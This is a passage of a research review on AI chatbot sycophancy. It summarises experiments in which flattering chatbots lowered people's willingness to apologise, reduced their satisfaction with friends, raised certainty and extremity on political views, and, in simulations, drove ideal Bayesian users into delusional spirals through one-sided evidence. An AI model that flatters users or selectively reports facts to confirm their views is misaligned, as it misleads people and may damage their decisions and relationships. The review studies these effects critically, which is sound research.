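Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in a July letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions the human baseline. In the passages quoted by Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real relationships, where people are likely to be sycophantic too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

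Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users regard AI as a neutral, outside source of information. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They wrote that it "remains an open question" whether people close to the user would differ from chatbots by more or by less.

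That is a good defence of the baseline for someone who wants a neutral opinion, because an automatic yes isn't what they asked for, however much their friends flatter them. Someone who rings their best friend knows the friend is on their side and can allow for it. But the extra check doesn't deal with Tappin's point, because online workers are strangers too. Nobody in these experiments talked to a friend or went without advice.

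If Tappin is right, we cannot learn from the study whether people who take their quarrels to ChatGPT apologise less than they otherwise would. The study is still useful for a decision developers have to make. OpenAI chooses how readily ChatGPT takes the user's side, though not whether the user talks to ChatGPT or to a sister. The live chat compared two versions of one model that differed in this respect, and the difference changed what people thought they owed someone else. However, no company would release the critical version, and replacing an agreeable chatbot with an even-handed one would presumably change people's views less.

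### Ordinary and neutral chatbots

Cheng and colleagues checked how closely their agreeable chatbot resembled ordinary ones. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chat, without the hidden instructions, and asked for the next reply. Both endorsed the user about as often as the agreeable chatbot did.

Hall and Hart compared three chatbots in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. According to a Korean summary, Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of the chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging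 one felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on all these measures.

This supports the view that ordinary chatbots are close to the agreeable end of the range, at least when people ask about relationships. It is weaker evidence on whether being challenged is good for people. As Lee points out, people can feel they have learned something and write at length without making a better decision. They may also write more because a chatbot has made them defensive. Hall and Hart's participants, like those of Cheng and colleagues, had only one conversation, so their trust in the challenging chatbot had no time to grow or fade.

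A neutral chatbot would be useful in such experiments, but it is hard to build. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep talking to. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) proposes grading replies about conflicts on five levels of validation. Such a scale could help researchers test whether a chatbot can sympathise with someone's anger without making them less willing to apologise, which comparing full approval with full disapproval cannot show.

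### What people did afterwards

Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair by asking participants how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. These are opinions about what one ought to do, and people often think they ought to apologise but don't. The vignettes gave participants nobody to apologise to, and the live chat was about a past conflict with a real person, with whom some participants may already have made up.

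The study's closest measure of behaviour was the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the vignettes. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. The difference is large, and writing an apology takes more effort than giving a rating. But nobody sent the messages, and the instructions had asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly repeat the ratings.

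Nobody checked whether participants in the live chat later rang the partner or sibling they had described. Answers to a follow-up a week later would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers told everyone at the end of the session that the experiment had determined the chatbot's stance, which was not a real judgement of their conduct. This protected participants from acting on a meaningless verdict, but it probably also weakened any lasting effect.

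Cheng told Stanford University (2026), "I worry that people will lose the skills" to deal with difficult social situations. Eight turns of chat about one old quarrel cannot show whether that happens over a longer period.

Some people say they act on chatbots' advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey, released in October 2026, of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group, or about 80 people, said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The figures do not show how many had made up their minds before asking.

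## Three weeks of agreeable advice: what happens to friends and family

Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that condemned the user, in a single conversation about one quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, from May 2026, adds a neutral chatbot and a three-week trial. For that paper, Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford and seven colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. They preregistered their main predictions and planned analyses for all five.

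The researchers hypothesise that sycophantic chatbots change the standard by which people judge their friends. Feeling understood by another person usually takes some work, because that person needs the story explained, may disagree and has troubles of their own. A sycophantic chatbot provides the same feeling with almost no effort. Someone who gets used to that may start to find friends and family slightly disappointing, even if they behave exactly as before.

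### Why the neutral chatbot matters

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also used a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning and gave counterarguments.

The team had GPT-4o draft the neutral chatbot's replies without any instruction about taking sides. Because language models usually lean towards agreement, the team then used a second request to a language model to remove validating language.

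With only a critical chatbot for comparison, the team could not have told whether agreement made friends seem worse or criticism made them seem kind by contrast. Including a neutral chatbot rules out the second explanation. But removing validation from its replies may also have removed ordinary sympathy, such as acknowledging that a situation sounds hard, so some of the differences could come from sympathy rather than agreement.

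### What people want from friends, and what the chatbot supplied

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. They wanted understanding, care and recognition much more from people than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rated the support they got.

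| Kind of support | Wanted from a close person more than from AI (*d*) | Sycophantic chatbot rated above neutral (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | no clear difference | no clear difference |

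The sycophantic chatbot was therefore strongest in the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family. It had no clear advantage in practical advice, which people are just as happy to get from a machine.

In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots about a problem, then thought about discussing it with a friend, relative or partner they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

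An effect of 0.18 is small, and these were only expectations, as nobody went on to have the conversation. The feeling of having talked enough could be good if it spares a sister from hearing about the same argument at work for the fourth time, but bad if it means she never hears about it at all.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

For the trial, the team recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each lasting at least seven turns, and 84% completed all 12.

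Participants chose from 16 topics covering relationships, work and personal habits. The researchers designed the topics around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. This makes the trial a good test of flattery but less representative of everyday use, where a user's plan often deserves support.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points narrower on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family. The gap could have narrowed because people became more inclined to ask the chatbot, without becoming any less inclined to ask friends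 and family.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). Both groups were fairly content. The difference is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The effects on the trial's main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI advice, so these effects do not seem to be confined to an obviously vulnerable minority.

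The result on satisfaction is less secure than the one on advice. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which the team had planned to examine but not as one of the trial's four main outcomes. Of those four, only inclination to seek advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. When researchers examine many secondary measures, one may differ by chance, so the satisfaction finding needs to be repeated in a trial that makes satisfaction a main outcome from the start.

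### Were people comparing their friends with the chatbot?

The researchers also asked participants how well they felt understood by their chatbot and by other people. The neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot, but the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher. Ibrahim's team propose that this narrower gap made social life less satisfying.

They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.43 points. The published figures imply that, within a group, people whose gap was one point narrower were about 0.18 points less satisfied. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.08 points, or 41% of the total 0.19-point difference in satisfaction.

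Random assignment supports only the first half of this calculation, because the researchers controlled who got which chatbot but not how large a gap each person felt. A bad week with a spouse could make someone feel both less understood at home and less satisfied with their social life, even if the chatbot had no effect.

The gap is also an awkward measure because it combines feelings about the chatbot with feelings about people. If satisfaction depended only on how well people felt understood by their friends, a smaller gap would still go with lower satisfaction, because people who feel misunderstood by friends have smaller gaps. Since the chatbot also narrows the gap by making people feel more understood by the AI, the calculation would show mediation even if nobody had compared the chatbot with their friends. The team found that feeling understood by the AI did not explain the drop in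 satisfaction on its own, which fits both their account and this alternative.

In a mediation analysis, the team attributed 59% of the shift in advice-seeking to feeling understood by the chatbot, 48% to finding it helpful and 34% to feeling good. These percentages add up to 141%, so they must overlap and cannot be separate shares of the cause.

Some people do describe comparing humans with chatbots. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), based on interviews with people who had AI partners, quotes a man who treated the chatbot Grok as "the perfect model" and compared it with imperfect human beings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes a user who wrote that the chatbot had "made it harder for real people to meet my expectations". These users had much closer ties to a chatbot than someone who discusses sleep habits with one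 for three weeks. Higher expectations may also be an improvement. One woman with an AI partner said that her former boyfriend "would not listen at all", and that she now realised she wanted somebody who would.

### What stayed the same

Participants in the sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as those in the neutral group (*d* = −0.03). They also felt about as well understood by other people (*d* = −0.08). The second result counts against the hypothesis, because if the chatbot had raised the standard for understanding, we might expect friends to score lower on this question. The narrower gap seems to have come mostly from higher ratings of the chatbot.

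Three weeks of agreement also did not reduce intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong (*d* = 0.01). The sycophantic group did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, and showed only a weak, statistically uncertain tendency to do so against people they knew. After conversations, they were no more certain of their views than the neutral group. But with roughly 340 people in each group, such estimates are uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, so the trial could have missed small effects.

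A chatbot that always takes users' side might make them think worse of the people they complain about, which would be a simpler explanation for the lower satisfaction. The team tested this on 1,099 people in a study separate from the main five. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and considered that person's perspective no less. Resentment could still build up over 12 conversations.

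### Why people preferred it

In the last of the five studies, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants had three turns with each style and did not know which was which. Those who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. The groups did not differ in how often they cited useful advice as their reason.

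The researchers infer that letting users choose a chatbot's personality will not protect them, because many will pick the flattering one. That seems right if the options are described only as friendly or direct. But participants chose after a brief chat and did not know about the possible effects on their relationships, so the study does not show what well-informed people would choose.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again, but had no clear effect on how understood people felt, how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The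 results don't rule out a small reduction in how right people thought they were.

### Compared with no chatbot at all

The paper's main text compares satisfaction only between chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, perhaps by helping people see a friend's side of things. The trial's no-AI group could have shown whether agreeable advice leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, but that group answered only the first and last surveys. Emotional well-being did not differ between the three chatbots, and there was a tentative sign that people who used any of them felt slightly better than those who used none.

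Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Their satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations relative to the other group, just short of statistical significance. Emotional state and broader well-being did not clearly change.

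Flattery about personal problems is unlikely to be the main reason, because only 3.2% of these users' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. A neutral chatbot can provide a recipe just as well as a sycophantic one, so a trial that compares the two won't detect a loss of human contact that both cause. That may be one reason the time people spent with others did not differ between Ibrahim's groups.

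This experiment has weaknesses too. Participants knew that they had given up AI, and the bonus was $80 for lasting two weeks but less than $6 for one day. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. But the difference in loneliness remained among those who answered a follow-up two weeks after the experiment ended.

Comfort with asking friends for advice may also change quickly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. People became less comfortable asking friends if the chatbot knew nothing about them or remembered their earlier conversations, but not if it worked from a questionnaire about their lives. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire version seemed more like a machine and so was a less natural substitute for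 a friend. However, after correction, comfort with asking friends did not differ significantly between people who used this version and those whose chatbot knew nothing about them. The researchers had no group without AI, so they could not tell how much comfort would have changed anyway.

### From three weeks to several years

Satisfaction is unlikely to keep falling by 0.19 points every three weeks, a rate that would take it from 5.7 to about 2.4 in a year. The difference in advice-seeking appeared early in the trial and then persisted, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a steady decline. People may also tire of constant agreement or learn to discount it.

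Participants did feel increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, and the rise was steeper than with the neutral one, although neither remembered earlier conversations. A chatbot with a memory might strengthen the feeling. Small changes could then reinforce each other. For example, a man who expects talking to his brother to be hard work might ring him less often, and the brother would come to know less about his life. Cheng told Stanford University that friction with other people can be productive for healthy relationships, and the brothers would have less of it. The trial found no reduction in contact that would start this process, but three weeks may be too short for one to appear.

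Longer studies are observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more deeply involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers measured all of these at the same time, so unhappiness or isolation may have led people to turn to chatbots more, rather than the reverse. Involvement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later involvement.

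In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the people who used AI to help them communicate said it had little or no effect on their relationships, and half said it helped. Those it helped tended to use it less over time because they had learned to manage the conversations themselves.

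## Flattery, self-regard and certainty

In the three-week trial, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot grew no surer of their views than people who talked to a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political opinions, in which 3,285 people had only one conversation each. There, a brief chat with a flattering chatbot did leave participants more certain, and also with more extreme opinions and a higher opinion of themselves.

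### One conversation about politics

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, talked to GPT-4o, and then rated both again. One of the four groups talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, and another to a chatbot that questioned it and suggested other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions. The control group chatted about owning cats and dogs, which shows how much ratings change when people simply answer the same questions twice.

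Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports figures from the September 2025 version of the paper. The sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. These changes are small. On a 100-point scale, an increase of 2.68 points would move someone's support for gun control from 80 to just under 83.

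The control group makes these results easier to interpret than those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared an agreeable chatbot only with a critical one. Here, the views of participants who used the two chatbots ended up about five points apart on extremity. Slightly more than half of that gap came from the flattering chatbot making views more extreme, and the rest came from the disagreeable one making them more moderate.

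GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when told to flatter, and gives little reason to think that an ordinary chat with ChatGPT about gun control makes people more extreme. GPT-4o may also be more even-handed about gun control than about a user's quarrel with a sister.

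The second experiment used GPT-5 with 1,019 people and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people. Across the three experiments, people consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones.

Participants also compared themselves with the average person on desirable traits, such as intelligence and empathy. Sycophantic chatbots raised these ratings. One person's high rating may be accurate, but randomly assigned groups should be similar on these traits, so if one group rates itself higher, the chatbot has probably inflated its members' self-regard. A chatbot's agreement with someone about immigration is not evidence of that person's empathy, so the rise may reflect the pleasant mood that follows a compliment.

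### Agreement can look like fairness

Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to respond one-sidedly. This is understandable, since someone convinced that abortion should be legal will probably think that a chatbot which agrees is simply right.

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (*d* = 2.32). But they may miss subtler agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang, who found that people often notice excessive flattery but may find a chatbot more authentic when it moves towards their opinion in a neutral tone.

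These perceptions make it harder for a franker chatbot to persuade people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who had reason to see a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive (*d* = −0.31). In Rathje's experiments, the disagreeable chatbots still made people's views more moderate, so participants can't have dismissed everything they read.

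### One-sided facts mattered more than praise

A flattering chatbot usually praises the user and supplies arguments for the user's side in the same reply. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment. Some sycophantic chatbots supported their agreement with facts, and others offered only validation. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way.

Sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

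Removing the compliments could therefore make a chatbot less likeable but just as misleading. One-sided facts are also harder to control, because each one can be true.

### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain mathematically why selected facts are enough. They imagine a user with no vanity and no wish to be right, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She has some initial evidence, *d*₀, and tells the chatbot her best guess. The chatbot gives her a new piece of evidence, *d*₁. Her belief in any hypothesis *h* then follows Bayes' rule:

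*P*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *P*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *P*(*h* | *d*₀) / *P*(*d*₁ | *d*₀)

The first term on the right is how likely the new evidence would be if *h* were true. The second is how strongly she believed *h* beforehand. The denominator is how likely the new evidence was across every hypothesis she thought possible.

Suppose she is trying to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and the first example is 2-4-6. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and 40% to "any three even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose too that one in five of the sets that fit the true rule happen to go up by two. (These numbers are invented.) She tells the chatbot her favourite guess, and it shows her 8-10-12. Such a set is certain under her guess and has a 20% chance under the true rule, so her confidence in the wrong answer becomes

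0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88.

A second set of the same kind takes it to 97%, and a third to over 99%.

Her arithmetic is correct, and 8-10-12 does fit the true rule, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked the example without regard to her guess. A chatbot that picks examples to confirm her guess would have shown her a set that goes up by two whichever rule was true. The example therefore gives her no evidence about which rule is true, and she should have stayed at 60%.

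Batista and Griffiths also prove that if people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, average belief in each hypothesis across many such users does not change. Of 1,000 people who start out like the woman in the example, 600 state the wrong rule and 400 the right one. All 600 see a set that goes up by two, and so do 80 of the 400 by chance. These 680 become 88% confident in the wrong rule, while the other 320 see a set like 14-2-30 and drop to zero. Average belief in the wrong rule is 0.68 × 0.88, or 60%, as before. With an unbiased chatbot, only 200 of the 1,000 would see a set that goes up by two, and the average would fall to about 18%.

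The flattered users are therefore more certain than before, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. This result depends on how people state their guesses. If all 1,000 told the chatbot only their favourite guess, everyone's confidence in the wrong rule would rise to 88%, and the group would move further from the truth.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the next set, and the researchers varied how it chose that set.

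| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Each group had only about 100 people, so the fivefold ratio is based on roughly six successes in the default group. The difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 34) is more informative. Some participants also left early, and 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating. Even if none of them had found the rule, about a quarter of the group would still have succeeded.

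Users of the default chatbot, which had not been instructed to flatter anybody, became slightly more confident even though 94% of them were wrong. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons for the chatbot's behaviour. Human-feedback training may have taught it to agree with users, and it may also have treated each guess as a request for examples that fit.

Random examples helped people find a number rule more than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. If somebody guesses "goes up by two", a chatbot might contradict them with the example 2-8-14, which still leaves "even numbers in rising order" as a tempting answer. A random example such as 14-2-30 rules out both. People who want to counter a chatbot's flattery may therefore do better with evidence chosen independently of their opinion than with a chatbot that argues against that opinion.

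Another group talked to a chatbot instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, a somewhat higher share than among users of the default chatbot. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that praise matters less than the choice of facts.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI. In Wason's original version, people made up their own sets of numbers and mostly tried ones that fitted their guess, so they misled themselves in much the same way. People who used the default chatbot may have done no worse than they would have done alone.

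Users may get less sycophantic answers if they don't reveal their own guess. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, but sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher when they expressed the same claim as a statement.

### Delusional spiralling in an ideal Bayesian user

An average over many users includes some who end up nearly certain of something false. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how often this would happen over a long conversation. They call it a delusional spiral when a user's confidence in a false claim keeps growing, and call the spiral catastrophic when that confidence reaches 99%.

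The model concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% confident in each answer and has 100 rounds of conversation with a chatbot. In each round she voices one of the two answers at random, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and replies. In an impartial reply, it picks one piece at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make the evidence up. The parameter π is the share of replies that are sycophantic.

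The user updates by Bayes' rule and, in the first version, assumes that every reply is impartial. Each report in favour of the false claim therefore multiplies her odds on it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, taking her confidence from 50% to 60% after one report and to 69% after two. Her confidence passes 99% once reports for the claim outnumber reports against it by 12. As she becomes more confident, she voices the claim more often and sycophantic replies confirm it more often, which raises her confidence further.

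Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended up deluded, because they received no information about the real world and the opinion they voiced first was random.

The team then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that can't state falsehoods but can still choose which truths to report. This reduced spirals without eliminating them, because the chatbot can often find a true fact that supports a false claim. In the model, when there are two pieces of evidence, at least one points the wrong way 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices the false claim will usually get a true fact in its favour. An impartial chatbot would give her one only 40% of the time.

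The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She started by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimated the true value from the pattern of replies. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they declined because the flattery became obvious. A chatbot that flattered only with true facts was harder to detect, and spirals kept increasing with π.

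The risk to this informed user is real but small. Her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, so when she is 99% sure of something, she should be wrong only about one time in a hundred. This means that at most about 1% of her conversations can end in a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

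The simulation shows that people needn't be foolish or careless to spiral in this way, at least if the chatbot is their only source of information, but it can't show that real people do. The user in the model never asks a doctor or reads a newspaper, which would usually help correct her beliefs. The model also leaves out praise, although *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in such conversations ascribed grand significance to the user.

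### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people who consulted a chatbot moved away from the choice they were leaning towards, the opposite of what these models would predict for ordinary use. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

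The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations narrower among those who chatted with it than among those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced the narrowing, but the gap was still no wider than among people who had no chat.

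Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect flattery and allow for it. Someone who knows that a friend likes everything learns little from the friend's praise but a lot from their hesitation. Similarly, the minority of arguments that go against the user's leaning may be informative. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others did, which fits this explanation because frequent users would know better what to expect.

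The warning banner that Ibrahim's team tested had no clear effect on the chatbot's influence, which fits this idea less well. Perhaps people learn to discount flattery through long experience, and a warning isn't enough.

People's answers can also become more similar without improving. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. But nobody can say how much a person should give a stranger, and if everyone hears similar arguments from the same chatbot, their choices may become more alike without becoming better.

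### Why the results differ

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also measured whether people rated themselves as better than others. Participants who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations higher relative to the average person than the neutral group did (*p* = 0.263), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants compared themselves with people they knew, the difference was 0.11 (*p* = 0.080). The trial would probably have detected a true effect of 0.2 but could easily have missed one of 0.1, so any rise in self-ratings is probably very small.

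The rise may also be temporary. Rathje and colleagues took their ratings around a single conversation, while the trial compared self-ratings before and after three weeks. If the effect of a compliment fades by the next morning, the short experiments would detect it but the trial might not. This can't explain the results on certainty, though, because participants in the trial reported their certainty after each conversation.

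The choice of comparison group explains part of the difference. People in the trial were more certain after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the challenging one, so without the neutral group, the trial's results would have seemed to match those of Rathje's experiments. But a contrast with criticism can't fully explain the increases Rathje found, because the people who discussed cats and dogs hadn't been criticised.

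Topic is a more promising explanation. A chatbot discussing gun control can draw on many facts that favour one side. When a user is wondering whether to end a friendship, almost all the chatbot's information about the friend comes from the user, so it can offer sympathy but little new evidence. If people become more certain because of one-sided facts, flattery should affect political opinions more than personal decisions. None of these studies tested the same chatbots on both kinds of topic with a neutral group for comparison.

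Differences in how much useful information the chatbot could provide may also explain why default chatbots did so badly in the number puzzle and fairly well in the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied. In the puzzle, the chatbot mainly chose examples, so a biased choice undermined almost all the help it could give. On a tax question, it could explain how to do the calculation, which helps even a user whose first guess it has just praised. People became more confident in both experiments, but the chatbot made them more accurate only in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

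## Companion-like AI over four weeks: wanting more while liking less

Besides agreeing with people, a chatbot can make them fond of it by acting like a companion, such as by joking, claiming to have feelings and taking an interest in their day. To test the effects of this behaviour, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They report the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. At first, people found companion-like versions much more engaging than cold ones. Most of that advantage disappeared over the month, yet people grew sadder about their conversations ending.

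### Dosing friendliness like a drug

Kirk and colleagues call companion-like behaviour "relationship-seeking". A developer can produce it with a written instruction, but users can undo it by asking for a different manner, and "half as friendly" is hard to specify in words. The team used a steering vector instead.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which we can picture as points in a space with a great many dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to traits of the model's replies. A steering vector *v* is one such direction, and researchers can add it to the activations while the model is running:

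new activations = original activations + λ*v*

The number λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm and sociable, and at −1 it is formal and distant.

To find *v*, the team generated about 16,000 examples, each with a friendly and an impersonal reply to the same message. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal one more likely. In a preliminary experiment, 297 people rated the replies as steadily friendlier as λ increased, and the replies stayed coherent. The steered model kept its manner when simulated users asked it to change, whereas models following written instructions often changed theirs.

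The friendlier versions of the model were also more sycophantic. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a narrower range, but its warmer versions probably flattered people more too, so some of the effects may come from the model agreeing with people rather than from its friendliness.

### How the trial worked

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and whether participants discussed UK policy or personal matters such as health and relationships. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes a day, then rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. Of those who began the conversations, 91% finished the month.

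Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The team did not randomly assign people between this study and the four-week one, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

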